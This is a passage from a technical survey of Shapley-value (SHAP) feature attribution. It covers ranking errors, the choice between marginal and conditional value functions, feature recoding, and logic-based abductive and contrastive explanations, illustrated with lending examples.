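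They explained every possible input, 3,200 in all, and counted the pairs of features that SHAP put in the wrong order. Six features form 15 possible pairs, nine form 36 and ten form 45.

| Dataset | Features | Possible pairs | Inputs | No wrong pairs | At most 4 wrong | At most 8 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 15 | 64 | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| mux6 | 6 | 15 | 64 | 50 | 64 | 64 |
| xd6 | 9 | 36 | 512 | 0 | 64 | 297 |
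| 3Of9 | 9 | 36 | 512 | 63 | 452 | 510 |
| mofn-3-7-10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| parity5+5 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 0 | 301 | 855 |

SHAP's order was completely right for 113 inputs (3.53%), all from two datasets. For over 70% of the inputs, it put more than four pairs of features in the wrong order. Huang and Marques-Silva report that more than eight pairs were wrong for close to 30% of the inputs, based on a total of 2,254 inputs with at most eight wrong pairs. Their counts for the individual datasets add up to only 1,990, which would raise the share with more than eight wrong pairs to 38%.

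Ten features can be arranged in 3.6 million ways, so a perfect order is a demanding standard. A random order would get 22.5 of the 45 pairs wrong on average. On inputs with ten features, SHAP never got more than 16 pairs wrong, and it got at most 12 wrong on 96% of them. Its order was much better than chance, but too unreliable for a user who needs to know whether a feature came third or fifth. Counting wrong pairs gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as a swap at the top, and it ignores how far apart the scores are.

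### Where the wrong pairs could come from

Coalition sampling is an unlikely cause of these errors, because KernelExplainer's default sample size covers every coalition of six, nine or ten features. Its scores are then exact for the given background data, as TreeSHAP's would be. Sampling could explain the errors only if the experiment used a smaller sample size or an explainer that samples random orders. Huang and Marques-Silva say they used the public SHAP package, but they don't specify the explainer, the sample size or the number of background rows in the main text or the appendix. They offer the code on request.

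The background data could produce wrong pairs even if SHAP evaluated every coalition. Suppose the small model's background has 100 rows drawn uniformly, of which 52 have x2 = 1, 48 have x3 = 1 and 25 have both. For the instance (1, 1, 1), features 2 and 3 score 0.71 and 0.79 instead of 0.75 each. About 94% of random backgrounds of this size would give the two features different scores.

Ties are probably common in these datasets. Huang and Marques-Silva print the exact order for one xd6 input, (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which the model rejects. From lowest to highest, the features are 7, 3, 2, 9, 8, 1, 4, 6 and 5. Suppose the model accepts an input if features 1 to 3 are all 1, or features 4 to 6, or features 7 to 9. The exact scores would then be:

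| Features | Exact score under this rule |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 | −0.034 |
| 4, 6 | 0.076 |
| 5 | −0.281 |

Sorted by absolute size, these scores reproduce the printed order, except that six features are tied for lowest and two for second lowest. If the tree follows this rule, 16 of the 36 pairs of features are tied and have no right order. A program that ordered tied features arbitrarily and counted every disagreement as an error would find eight wrong pairs on average, even if SHAP made no real mistakes. Every xd6 input would have some ties, because at least two of any three yes-or-no values are equal. These ties might explain why SHAP never matched the exact order on this dataset.

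The tree might instead differ slightly from the rule, which would turn the ties into very small gaps. Huang and Marques-Silva don't say how they treated ties. Repeating the experiment with every possible input as background data and counting ties separately would show how many errors remain. The comparison is good evidence that SHAP's complete order can differ from the exact one in small models, but it doesn't measure how much error comes from sampling coalitions.

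Two orders may also differ for reasons unrelated to estimation. *The Explanation Game* (2025) compares SHAP's order with that of nuSHAP, a program that scores features with a different value function. It measures agreement by rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for identical orders. The values ranged from 0 to 0.84. Since the two programs use different value functions, their orders could differ this much even if both calculated their scores exactly.

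### Repeated runs on realistic data

Sampling matters more for the German Credit data, which have 20 features in the version Goldwasser and Hooker used. These features form over a million coalitions, and SHAP's default budget of 2,088 samples covers 0.2% of them. With that budget, their test confirmed only the first place for the median input at α = 0.05, and the first two places at α = 0.2. In the best case it confirmed six. For over a quarter of the inputs, it couldn't confirm the first place at α = 0.05.

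These figures mean that a lender with one run's results would often be unable to rule out a different leading feature. An unconfirmed order may still be correct, so the leading feature didn't necessarily change in a quarter of the runs.

A second experiment measured changes between runs directly. Goldwasser and Hooker explained 30 predictions of a neural network trained on census data, 50 times each, using order sampling with draws divided equally among the features. The total number of draws matched what StableSHAP had needed to confirm the top two or top five features. Order sampling had higher error rates than StableSHAP in every setting, often above the permitted 10% or 20%. For one input, StableSHAP took only its initial 100 draws for marital status, which ranked first by a wide margin, and used the rest on features whose ranks were uncertain.

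The results may not carry over exactly to the SHAP package. Goldwasser and Hooker averaged each coalition's value over only ten random draws of the absent features, which adds to the variation between runs. KernelExplainer uses the same background rows for every coalition, so its order may be more stable. But if those rows put two features in the wrong order, the error will recur in every run.

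## How absent features are filled in

A model can't run on an incomplete input, so SHAP has to substitute some value for every absent feature. The first section defined a coalition's value as the model's average output while the absent features vary, but didn't specify how they vary. Each way of varying them defines a different value function, and so a different set of exact scores for the same model and instance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

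### Four rules for an absent feature

Let x_S stand for the instance's values on the features in S. The main rules are:

- The single-baseline rule takes all absent values from one fixed reference input b, so v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest).
- The marginal rule averages over the whole population and ignores the values of the present features: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. Other names for it are "interventional" and "off-manifold".
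- The conditional rule averages only over inputs that share the instance's values on S: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Other names are "observational" and "on-manifold".
- TreeSHAP's path-dependent rule works only for trees. At a split on a present feature, it follows the instance. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way.

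Suppose an applicant's age of 19 is present and the years in their current job are absent. The marginal rule may fill in 30 years, because some people in the population have held their current job that long. The conditional rule fills in only values that occur among 19-year-olds.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proves that the two rules give the same scores if the features are independent. This is why the small model f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 did not require a choice between them. Marginal scores are the average of the single-baseline scores obtained by using each member of the population as the baseline.

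A variant of the marginal rule draws each absent feature separately, which also breaks the links among them. This produces even more impossible inputs, but analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated it the clearest version.

### One feature and its copy

The model f(x1, x2) = x1 ignores its second input. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 always equals x1. The model returns 1 for the instance (1, 1) and 0.5 on average, so the scores must add up to the difference, 0.5, under both the marginal and the conditional rule.

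| Features in S | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x2 alone is present. Under the marginal rule, x1 still varies, so the average stays at 0.5. Under the conditional rule, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so the average rises to 1. Averaging each feature's gains over the two possible orders gives marginal scores of 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, and conditional scores of 0.25 for each.

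The single-baseline rule gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0 if the baseline is (0, 0), and gives both features 0 if it is (1, 1). The path-dependent rule gives x1 a score of 0.5 and x2 a score of 0, because the tree for this model splits only on x1.

The model g = x2 returns the same output as f on every input that can occur. For g, the marginal scores swap to 0 and 0.5, while the conditional scores stay at 0.25 each, so only marginal scores can show which copy the model uses.

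The path-dependent rule can disagree with both the marginal and conditional rules. Suppose a model returns 1 only if x1 and x2 are both 1, each feature equals 1 half the time, and the two agree in 90% of inputs. The features are interchangeable in both the model and the data, and for the instance (1, 1) the marginal and conditional rules give each a score of 0.275. But if the tree tests x1 first, the path-dependent scores are 0.475 for x1 and 0.075 for x2. When only x2 is present, the path-dependent rule gives the two branches at x1 equal weight, although 90% of the training rows with x2 = 1 also have x1 = 1. A tree that tests x2 first has the same outputs, but the two scores are swapped.

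Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) found in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that TreeSHAP's scores for a random forest roughly followed the marginal ones but were larger for the most predictive feature, which trees tend to test early. Scott Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the rule behind these scores assumes features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". Recent TreeSHAP releases use the marginal rule by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

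### The case for the marginal rule

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP's scores with the conditional rule in 2017. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they assumed that features are independent and used marginal averages as an approximation. In the copied-feature example, KernelSHAP with representative background data therefore returns scores of 0.5 and 0. These scores are exact under the marginal definition, but each is off by 0.25 under the conditional one.

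Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was the right target all along. They separate an applicant's real income from the income that someone types into the program. The typed value causes the program's output, and anyone can change it without changing the applicant or the other inputs. To find the effect of setting some inputs to the instance's values, one should therefore let the rest vary as they normally do. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks an intervention,

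E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal rule. The argument doesn't depend on what causes what in the applicant's life, because it concerns only the program. Janzing and colleagues also use it to reject attempts to "improve" SHAP with better conditional averages.

One experiment compared the marginal and conditional rules on linear models, using the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average as the correct score. The marginal scores came much closer. But for a linear model, that formula is the marginal score, whether or not the features are dependent. The experiment therefore couldn't have favored the conditional rule, and a defender of that rule has no reason to accept that formula as the correct score.

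Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional rule because it credits features the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the fitting method set seven of the ten coefficients to zero. The conditional rule still gave those seven features nonzero scores. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such a score that a model relies on a forbidden feature.

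Giving a nonzero score to a copied feature that the model ignores doesn't violate Shapley's null-player axiom. As Chen and colleagues point out, the axiom concerns the game v, and in the conditional game, adding the copied feature to the empty coalition changes its value. Sundararajan and Najmi want the axioms to hold for the model itself. They prove that the single-baseline rule is the only method that meets a list of such requirements, including that changing units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the scores. The theorem takes the baseline as given, so users still have to choose one.

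Janzing and colleagues disagree with Sundararajan and Najmi on one point, whether features that a model treats alike should always get equal scores. Suppose f = x1 + x2, each feature is independently 1 or 2, and the instance is (2, 2). If x1 equals 2 with probability p and x2 equals 2 with probability q, the scores are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ when p and q differ. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this difference as a failure of symmetry, since the model treats both features alike. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable that the more unusual value gets more credit for an unusual output.

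### The case for the conditional rule

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, ask instead how best to guess the model's output from only the features in S. Under squared error, the best guess is the conditional average. They warn that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. Their extended version of KernelSHAP estimates conditional averages, and they report that it comes closer to the true Shapley values. By "true" they mean values based on conditional averages, so this comparison also assumes that conditional averages are the right choice, which is the point in dispute.

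Frye and colleagues object that the marginal rule runs the model on inputs that never occur. Training did not include such inputs, so the model's outputs for them may be meaningless. They argue that this also undermines the claim that marginal scores reveal how the model works, because splicing rows together is not a controlled test of the model.

Frye and colleagues' best evidence comes from an experiment with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In a normal point, the features are all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the 1% that are outliers, the first five features have the opposite value from the rest. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features had the five largest scores.

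The marginal rule failed for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional rule failed far less often. The marginal rule fills in absent features from other rows, which mixes zeros and ones and creates artificial outliers.

This test is fairer than the other two because the correct answer comes from how the points were made and doesn't depend on either formula. However, Frye and colleagues knew the distribution that generated the data and could sample the conditional averages directly, which users with real data can't do. The test also concerns why a point is unusual rather than how the detector reacts when someone changes its inputs.

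In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict from ten yes-or-no features whether a person had taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. These gains agreed with the original forest's conditional scores, averaged over the data. Frye and colleagues consider it a strength that the scores show which features predict the outcome. On Janzing and colleagues' view, this is a weakness because the user asked about the model. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that doesn't use body mass index. The feature still has a high conditional score because arm circumference and blood pressure carry similar information.

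Giving a score to a feature the model doesn't use may be the right result for someone looking for a proxy. If a lender's model uses neighborhood, and neighborhood closely tracks race, the conditional rule gives race a score even when race isn't an input to the model. Chen and colleagues recommend the marginal rule for debugging a model's formula and the conditional rule for finding what information the model depends on. Practice remains divided. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but TreeSHAP uses the marginal one by default.

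### Kumar and colleagues' objection to both rules

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a "catch-22". In their example against the marginal rule, one of a model's features is always the product of two others. If those two are present with values of 2 and 3, the third must be 6, but the marginal rule fills it in with values from the whole population. The scores therefore depend on unrealistic inputs, which developers can exploit to build a model whose scores look innocuous.

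The conditional rule avoids such inputs, but its scores depend on which features count as players. Take f = A·B, where A and B are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the instance (1, 1), both score 0.375. Now add a feature C that is an exact copy of B. The predictions don't change, but the conditional scores do:

| Players | A | B | C | B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
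| A, B | 0.375 | 0.375 | – | 0.375 |
| A, B, C | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |

A and B had equal scores before C was included, but A's score is now two and a half times B's. B gets no credit whenever C enters before it, while A more often enters after B's information is already available. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive feature, two fairness audits of effectively the same model would report different scores for it.

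The same effect explains another complaint by Sundararajan and Najmi, that conditional scores for a sum of two models needn't equal the sum of the two models' scores. In their example, each model has only one feature as a player, while the sum has two. If both features are players for each model and for the sum, the scores do add up.

One proposed remedy uses causal knowledge. If B causes C, the calculation considers only orders in which B enters before C. C then scores zero and B gets the whole 0.333, but A's score stays at 0.417, so adding C still changes the scores. Kumar and colleagues consider the need for such prior knowledge a significant limitation, and Chen and colleagues note that users rarely know the causal graph.

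Kumar and colleagues also raise objections that apply when features are independent and the two rules agree. Suppose a model multiplies two features that both average 0. For the instance (0.1, 10), the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5, although one value is a hundred times the other. They attribute this to the additivity axiom, which suits models that add separate effects but has little meaning for models that multiply them.

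People also can't tell from a positive score what to change. Suppose f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so x gets a score of 2. Any change to x would lower her output, though she might conclude from the score that raising x would help. Kumar and colleagues advise against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

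Chen and colleagues reply that the problem of choosing between two rules is not unique to Shapley values. Correlated features cause the same trouble in linear regression, where quite different coefficients can predict equally well. This answers the "catch-22" objection but not the objections about multiplication and action.

### Which errors a sampling bound covers

Under the marginal rule, software usually estimates the averages from a sample of background rows rather than the whole population. In the copied-feature example, the exact score of x1 for a given sample is 1 minus the average of x1 in those rows. With 100 random rows, the score falls between 0.4 and 0.6 about 96% of the time, and evaluating every coalition doesn't narrow that range.

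Each score is an average of single-baseline scores, one per row. If the rows are a random sample, this average is unbiased, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as it did to the average over feature orders. For a model that outputs a probability, 100 rows guarantee only that a given score is within 0.27 of its population value with 95% probability.

A bound on the number of orders also covers the error from sampling rows if the program draws a fresh row from the population for every order. If the program instead reuses a stored file of 100 rows, as KernelExplainer does, the bound applies only to the gap between the estimate and the exact score for that file.

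Chen and colleagues suggest that users who can process only a few rows choose them by clustering, to represent the data better. The rows are then no longer a random sample, so Hoeffding's bound no longer applies. Cluster averages can also be meaningless for categories. If a dataset codes occupations as whole numbers, an average code may not correspond to any occupation.

Changing the reference population changes the question being asked, as in the earlier comparison with previous customers, so no bound on sampling error covers this choice. Sundararajan and Najmi see some value in the freedom to choose. For a refused applicant, a lender could choose a baseline with the same age and other unchangeable features, so that all the credit goes to features the applicant can change.

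The conditional rule is harder to apply because it needs a separate distribution for every coalition, and nobody knows those distributions. The obvious estimate averages the model's output over the rows that match the instance on the present features. But if those features include a height of 5.879 feet, the only match may be the instance itself. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if all of the instance's values are unique in the data, every feature gets the same score, whatever the model does. Any single feature then identifies the instance, so whichever enters first gets all the credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to make the scores equal. Counting near matches avoided this problem but made the scores depend on how "near" was defined.

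Other methods fit a model of the data. In one version, Aas and colleagues assume that the features follow a normal distribution, which makes the conditional averages easy to calculate. Frye and colleagues train a neural network either to generate plausible values for the absent features or to predict the original model's output directly from the present ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses networks already trained to make predictions from tabular data.

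As with the substitute models described earlier, sampling more orders doesn't remove the error in a method's estimates of the conditional averages. Users can rarely bound that error because the true averages are unknown except in artificial data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that neither shapr nor xplainfi, two packages that estimate conditional Shapley importances, provides confidence intervals with established coverage for them.

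### Merging and recoding features

Data preparation can change SHAP scores. Aas and colleagues suggest adding the scores of dependent features to make an explanation easier to read. In the example with A, B and the copy C, adding the scores of B and C gives 0.333, whereas merging the two into one player before computing the scores gives 0.375. A report that lists a score for "credit history" should therefore state whether the features were combined before or after scoring.

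The numbers used to code a category can also affect its score. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. Being male gets a score of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if it is coded as 1, even though the two versions of the model make identical predictions. Using the average as the baseline removes the difference.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how ordinary recoding of US census data affects SHAP scores. They kept the trained model fixed and replaced each person's age with the median of one of 12 age ranges. For one person, age dropped from first to fifth in the importance ranking. The paper gives this person's original age score as both 0.99 and −0.59, so the ranks are safer to rely on. Where age ranked first, it frequently fell by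 three to five places, and the largest shift in any case was 20 places. Merging White people with either Asian or Black people into one category could reduce the score for race to almost zero.

Some of these changes might have been random variation between runs. Patel (2026) measured that variation separately in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. He trained a random forest on census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then grouped ages into 3, 5 or 10 ranges, each in two ways. He used KernelSHAP to explain the predictions for the same 120 people each time. In all six versions, the score for age changed more than it did between repeated runs on the original ages. The median ratio of the first change to the second ranged from 2.4 to 59.

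The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the people. For between 45% and 94%, depending on the version, the score for age changed by a large amount but the class stayed the same. "Large" means larger than 95% of the changes between repeated runs, so some of these differences may be too small to matter to a user. The order of the features barely changed, with a median rank correlation above 0.979, where 1 means an identical order. Hwang and colleagues reported drops of several places, which is compatible with this result because they used other models and data, and because individual cases can shift a lot even when the median is high.

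Patel also proves that, for KernelSHAP, grouping ages inside the model is the same as explaining the original model after changing the ages of the person and the background rows. With three ranges of equal width, everyone under 41.3 counts as 29.2 years old. A 40-year-old's age score, whether exact or estimated, is then the score of someone almost eleven years younger.

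## What it means for a feature to matter to a decision

In Patel's census experiment, grouping ages often changed the age score greatly without changing the predicted class. Whether that makes the score misleading depends on what the score is meant to show about the decision.

Suppose a lender approves existing customers who have a clean record with it, and approves anyone else who has a good outside credit rating. Let x1 = 1 for an existing customer, x2 = 1 for a clean record and x3 = 1 for a good rating. The classifier is then

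κ = (x1 and x2) or (not x1 and x3)

The lender refuses an applicant with the values (1, 0, 1). She is an existing customer with a good rating but a blemished record. Did her rating contribute to the decision?

### Four meanings of "contributed"

The question could mean any of these:

- Did the rating move the output away from its average? If all eight inputs are equally likely, the classifier approves half of them, but it approves three quarters of those with a good rating. So the rating did move the average, though toward approval.
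- Does fixing the rating, together with other features, force the refusal?
- Can changing the rating, together with other features, reverse the refusal?
- Does the rating cause the outcome in the world, such as whether she repays?

SHAP's scores are based on how much fixing a feature's value changes the model's average output. That average depends on both the model and a distribution of inputs. Whether a feature's value forces a decision, or whether changing it can reverse the decision, depends only on the model and which inputs are possible.

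Whether a feature affects the model's decision is a separate question from whether it causes an applicant to default. If the credit bureau changes its formula and an applicant's rating drops, the lender's decision may change even though her ability to repay hasn't. Losing her job could make her default, but this model has no feature for employment. The rules on refusal notices concern the lender's decision, not the causes of default.

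### Sets that force a decision and sets that can reverse it

Let a be the instance. Létoffé and colleagues define the two kinds of explanation in two steps each:

- A set S forces the decision if κ(x) = κ(a) for every input x that agrees with a on S. An abductive explanation is a set that forces the decision and has no smaller subset that does.
- A set T can reverse the decision if κ(x) ≠ κ(a) for some input x that agrees with a outside T. A contrastive explanation is a set that can reverse the decision and has no smaller subset that can.

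A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, irrelevant if it occurs in none, and necessary if it occurs in all of them.

An applicant with the values (1, 1, 1) is approved. Features 1 and 2 together guarantee approval, because an existing customer with a clean record is approved whatever her rating. Features 2 and 3 together also guarantee it, because the lender would approve her on her record if she is a customer and on her rating if she isn't. No single feature guarantees approval. Changing feature 2 alone reverses the decision, and so does changing features 1 and 3 together, but not changing just one of those two.

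| Instance | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations | Relevant | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | Approve | {1, 2}, {2, 3} | {2}, {1, 3} | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | Refuse | {1, 2} | {1}, {2} | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

For the refused applicant, only {1, 2} forces the decision, so her rating is irrelevant. Although the rating moved the average, it is not part of any minimal change that would reverse the refusal. The next section compares this result with the Shapley scores for the same classifier.

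A feature that is "irrelevant" in this narrow sense can still affect which changes would reverse the decision. The refused applicant could get approved by ceasing to be a customer, but only because her rating is good. With a bad rating, at (1, 0, 0), she would have to change features 1 and 3 together, and feature 3 would be relevant. Abductive explanations list the grounds for a decision and tend to leave out features that counted against it. In a linear classifier they always do, because fixing a value that counts against the decision can't help to force it. Someone who wants to know what counted in an applicant's favor as well as against her needs another kind of explanation.

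A contrastive explanation also doesn't specify how to change its features to get a different decision. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) points out that altering the features changes the decision only if one alters them properly. If {debt} is a contrastive explanation of a refusal, some other amount of debt would lead to approval, probably a smaller one.

### Why forcing and reversing pick out the same features

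In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) describe abductive explanations as answers to "Why this prediction?" and contrastive ones as answers to "Why not another?". They proved that the full set of either kind of explanation determines the full set of the other, building on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. It is minimal if no member can be dropped. By the theorem, the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. For (1, 1, 1), the contrastive explanations are {2} and {1, 3}, so a minimal hitting set consists of feature 2 and either feature 1 or feature 3. The abductive explanations are therefore {1, 2} and {2, 3}.

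If S forces the decision, changing only features outside S can't reverse it, so every contrastive explanation includes a feature in S. If S doesn't force the decision, some change outside S reverses it, and that change contains a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with S. So S forces the decision exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. The argument also works with the roles exchanged.

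A feature occurs in some abductive explanation if and only if it occurs in some contrastive one, as Marques-Silva notes, so either kind of explanation could define relevance. This holds because the explanations of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of the other kind, and any member of a hitting set that hit nothing could be dropped. A feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can reverse the decision.

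The theorem can also be used to check explanations that people find by eye. Ignatiev and colleagues use a textbook decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. The person skips anything long, reads anything short that starts a new thread, and reads a short follow-up only if the author is known. For a short item by a known author in a new thread, they name {length, thread} as the only abductive explanation, but {length, author} also forces the prediction. The contrastive explanations are {length} and {author, thread}, and the minimal hitting sets of these are {length, thread} and {length, author}.

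### Numerical outputs

When a model outputs a price or a probability, almost any change to the input changes the output a little, so "the same decision" needs a tolerance. Létoffé and colleagues treat two outputs as the same if they differ by at most a chosen amount, and leave the other definitions unchanged.

For the earlier model f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), where the output is 3, the explanations are:

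| Tolerance | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | {2, 3} | {2}, {3} | 2, 3 |
| 2 | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | the empty set | none | none |

Feature 1 is relevant at a tolerance of 0, irrelevant at 1 and relevant again at 2. At a tolerance of 1, the output must stay at 2 or more, which x2·x3 can guarantee without x1, but x1 can't guarantee alone. At a tolerance of 2, an output of 1 is close enough, and x1 = 1 guarantees that by itself. So a claim that a feature is irrelevant to a numerical output means little unless the tolerance is given.

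### When either of two features would be enough

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with heavy debt or a recent default, and an applicant has both. Removing only one would not change the refusal, so a test that changes one feature at a time shows no effect from either, as in the "1 OR 1" example. Philosophers call such cases overdetermined. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) still counts both factors as actual causes.

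The logical definitions agree. The abductive explanations are {debt} and {default}, so both features are relevant and neither is necessary. The only contrastive explanation is {debt, default}. An applicant who hears only the explanation {debt} has a true and sufficient reason, but she may pay off the debt and be refused again. She needs the contrastive explanation to find out what she would have to change.

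Relevance is all or nothing, so it doesn't show how many other features must change along with a given feature to reverse a decision. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) presents a measure that does. A feature is an actual cause of a classifier's output if changing it reverses the output after certain other features, if any, have changed, and those other changes alone don't reverse it. Its responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. Debt and default each have a responsibility of 1/2. If ten grounds for refusal had applied, each would have 1/10. In the approval at (1, 1, 1), the clean record has 1, and the other two features have 1/2 each. Bertossi's causes are causes of the classifier's output, so they concern what reverses a decision, not what causes an outcome in the world.

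### Inputs that can't occur

The explanations for (1, 1, 1) relied on changing features 1 and 3 to get (0, 1, 0), an impossible input that describes someone who isn't a customer but has a clean record as one. If the definitions consider only possible inputs, everyone with a clean record is a customer, so {2} forces the approval by itself and features 1 and 3 become irrelevant.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, prove that taking such constraints into account never makes the reasons longer and sometimes makes them shorter. It can also change a verdict on discrimination, as examples by Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, show:

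- A rule pays a bonus to employees who have met their goals and are either female or not pregnant. For a pregnant woman who gets the bonus, the only abductive explanation over all inputs is that she is female and met her goals. But everyone is either female or not pregnant, so meeting the goals is enough, and the apparent dependence on sex disappears.
- An adoption agency's rule uses three features: whether the child is of the same race as the first parent, whether the child is of the same race as the second, and whether the parents are of the same race as each other. When all three are true, the only explanation over all inputs is that the child matches both parents. Among the combinations that can occur, however, the rule approves exactly the same-race couples, so ignoring the constraint hides discrimination against mixed-race couples.

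Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that excluding impossible inputs can turn a feature the model doesn't use into an explanation. Suppose a clinic's program permits an X-ray for anyone who isn't pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. For a male patient, "not pregnant" forces the decision, but so does "male", although the program doesn't use sex. There can also be many such explanations. In another of their examples, a model with 21 features returns the last one, which is 1 exactly when at least 10 of the other 20 are. When all 21 features equal 1, the decision has 184,756 explanations besides the last feature itself.

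The proposed remedy compares how many possible inputs each explanation covers. "Not pregnant" covers all men and most women, while "male" covers only the men, so the wider explanation replaces the narrower one. The same rule removes all 184,756 extra explanations. But it can't distinguish a feature from an exact copy, because both cover the same inputs. In the copied-feature example from the previous section, the copy that the model doesn't use would still count as relevant. Defining relevance by which features force a decision therefore doesn't avoid the dispute between marginal and conditional scores, which has a counterpart in logic.

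Users also seldom have a list of the impossible inputs. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) observes that most work on formal explanations assumes every input is possible, even an elephant with wings in a dataset of animals, and suggests learning the constraints from training data. But a learned constraint may wrongly exclude an input that later occurs, and a set of features that supposedly forces the decision may then fail to do so.

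### Features that matter only in very rare inputs

A set of features does not force a decision if even one input in a trillion is an exception. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an extreme example. A model has 1,000 yes-or-no features, of which the first is worth 1,000 points and the others 1 point each, and it approves applicants at 1,250 points. For an applicant who has all the features, the abductive explanations are the sets made up of the first feature and any 250 others, so all 1,000 features are relevant.

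Yet the first feature alone nearly guarantees approval. If each of the others is present independently with probability 1/2, an applicant with the first feature will have about 500 of them and needs only 250. Subercaseaux and colleagues put the probability of approval at 0.999999 or more, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of refusal is below 10⁻⁵⁴. An explanation with one feature is also far easier to use than one with 251.

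The usual answer is to relax the definition. A set S is probabilistically sufficient at level p if

P( κ(x) = κ(a) | x agrees with a on S ) ≥ p

At p = 1, this is the strict definition again if every possible input has a positive probability. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studied such sets for yes-or-no classifiers and connected them to Shapley values. The probability in the definition is the coalition's value v(S) for an approved applicant and 1 − v(S) for a refused one. Shapley scores divide the gains in v among the features, whereas the aim with probabilistic sufficiency is to find a small coalition whose value is already close to the prediction.

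If a set of features forces a decision, adding features to it can't undo that. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) stresses that this no longer holds when the set only has to preserve the decision with at least a given probability. For the refused applicant at (1, 0, 1), with all eight inputs equally likely, fixing only her blemished record keeps the refusal in 75% of cases. Fixing her good rating as well reduces this to 50%, because the rating would get her approved if she weren't a customer. So {2} is sufficient at p = 0.75, but the larger set {2, 3} isn't. Someone who shrinks a set by testing the removal of one feature at a time can therefore stop too early and miss a smaller set that works. The section on guaranteed methods covers algorithms that search for these sets.

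Checking a proposed set is easier. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 random inputs are enough to estimate its probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many features the model has. But such a sample cannot show that the probability is exactly 1.

The relaxed definition also needs a distribution, unlike the strict one. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a bank customer who receives an explanation at the 95% level, meaning that the bank would also refuse 95% of applicants with the same profile. That reading is right only if the probability is calculated over real applicants. Their algorithm assumes that every combination of the free features is equally likely, and 95% of combinations may cover a very different share of real applicants.

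Whether an explanation should include a rare exception depends on who is asking. Suppose a program approves everyone with a high income, except women in one rare combination of circumstances. For a man with a high income, {income} is sufficient at p = 0.999999, so the explanation omits his sex. That may suit the man, but an auditor looking for discrimination needs the strict definition, under which his sex is relevant.

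## The argument that exact scores can mislead

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that Shapley scores could direct people to the wrong features even if software always computed them exactly. Their argument rests on three claims:

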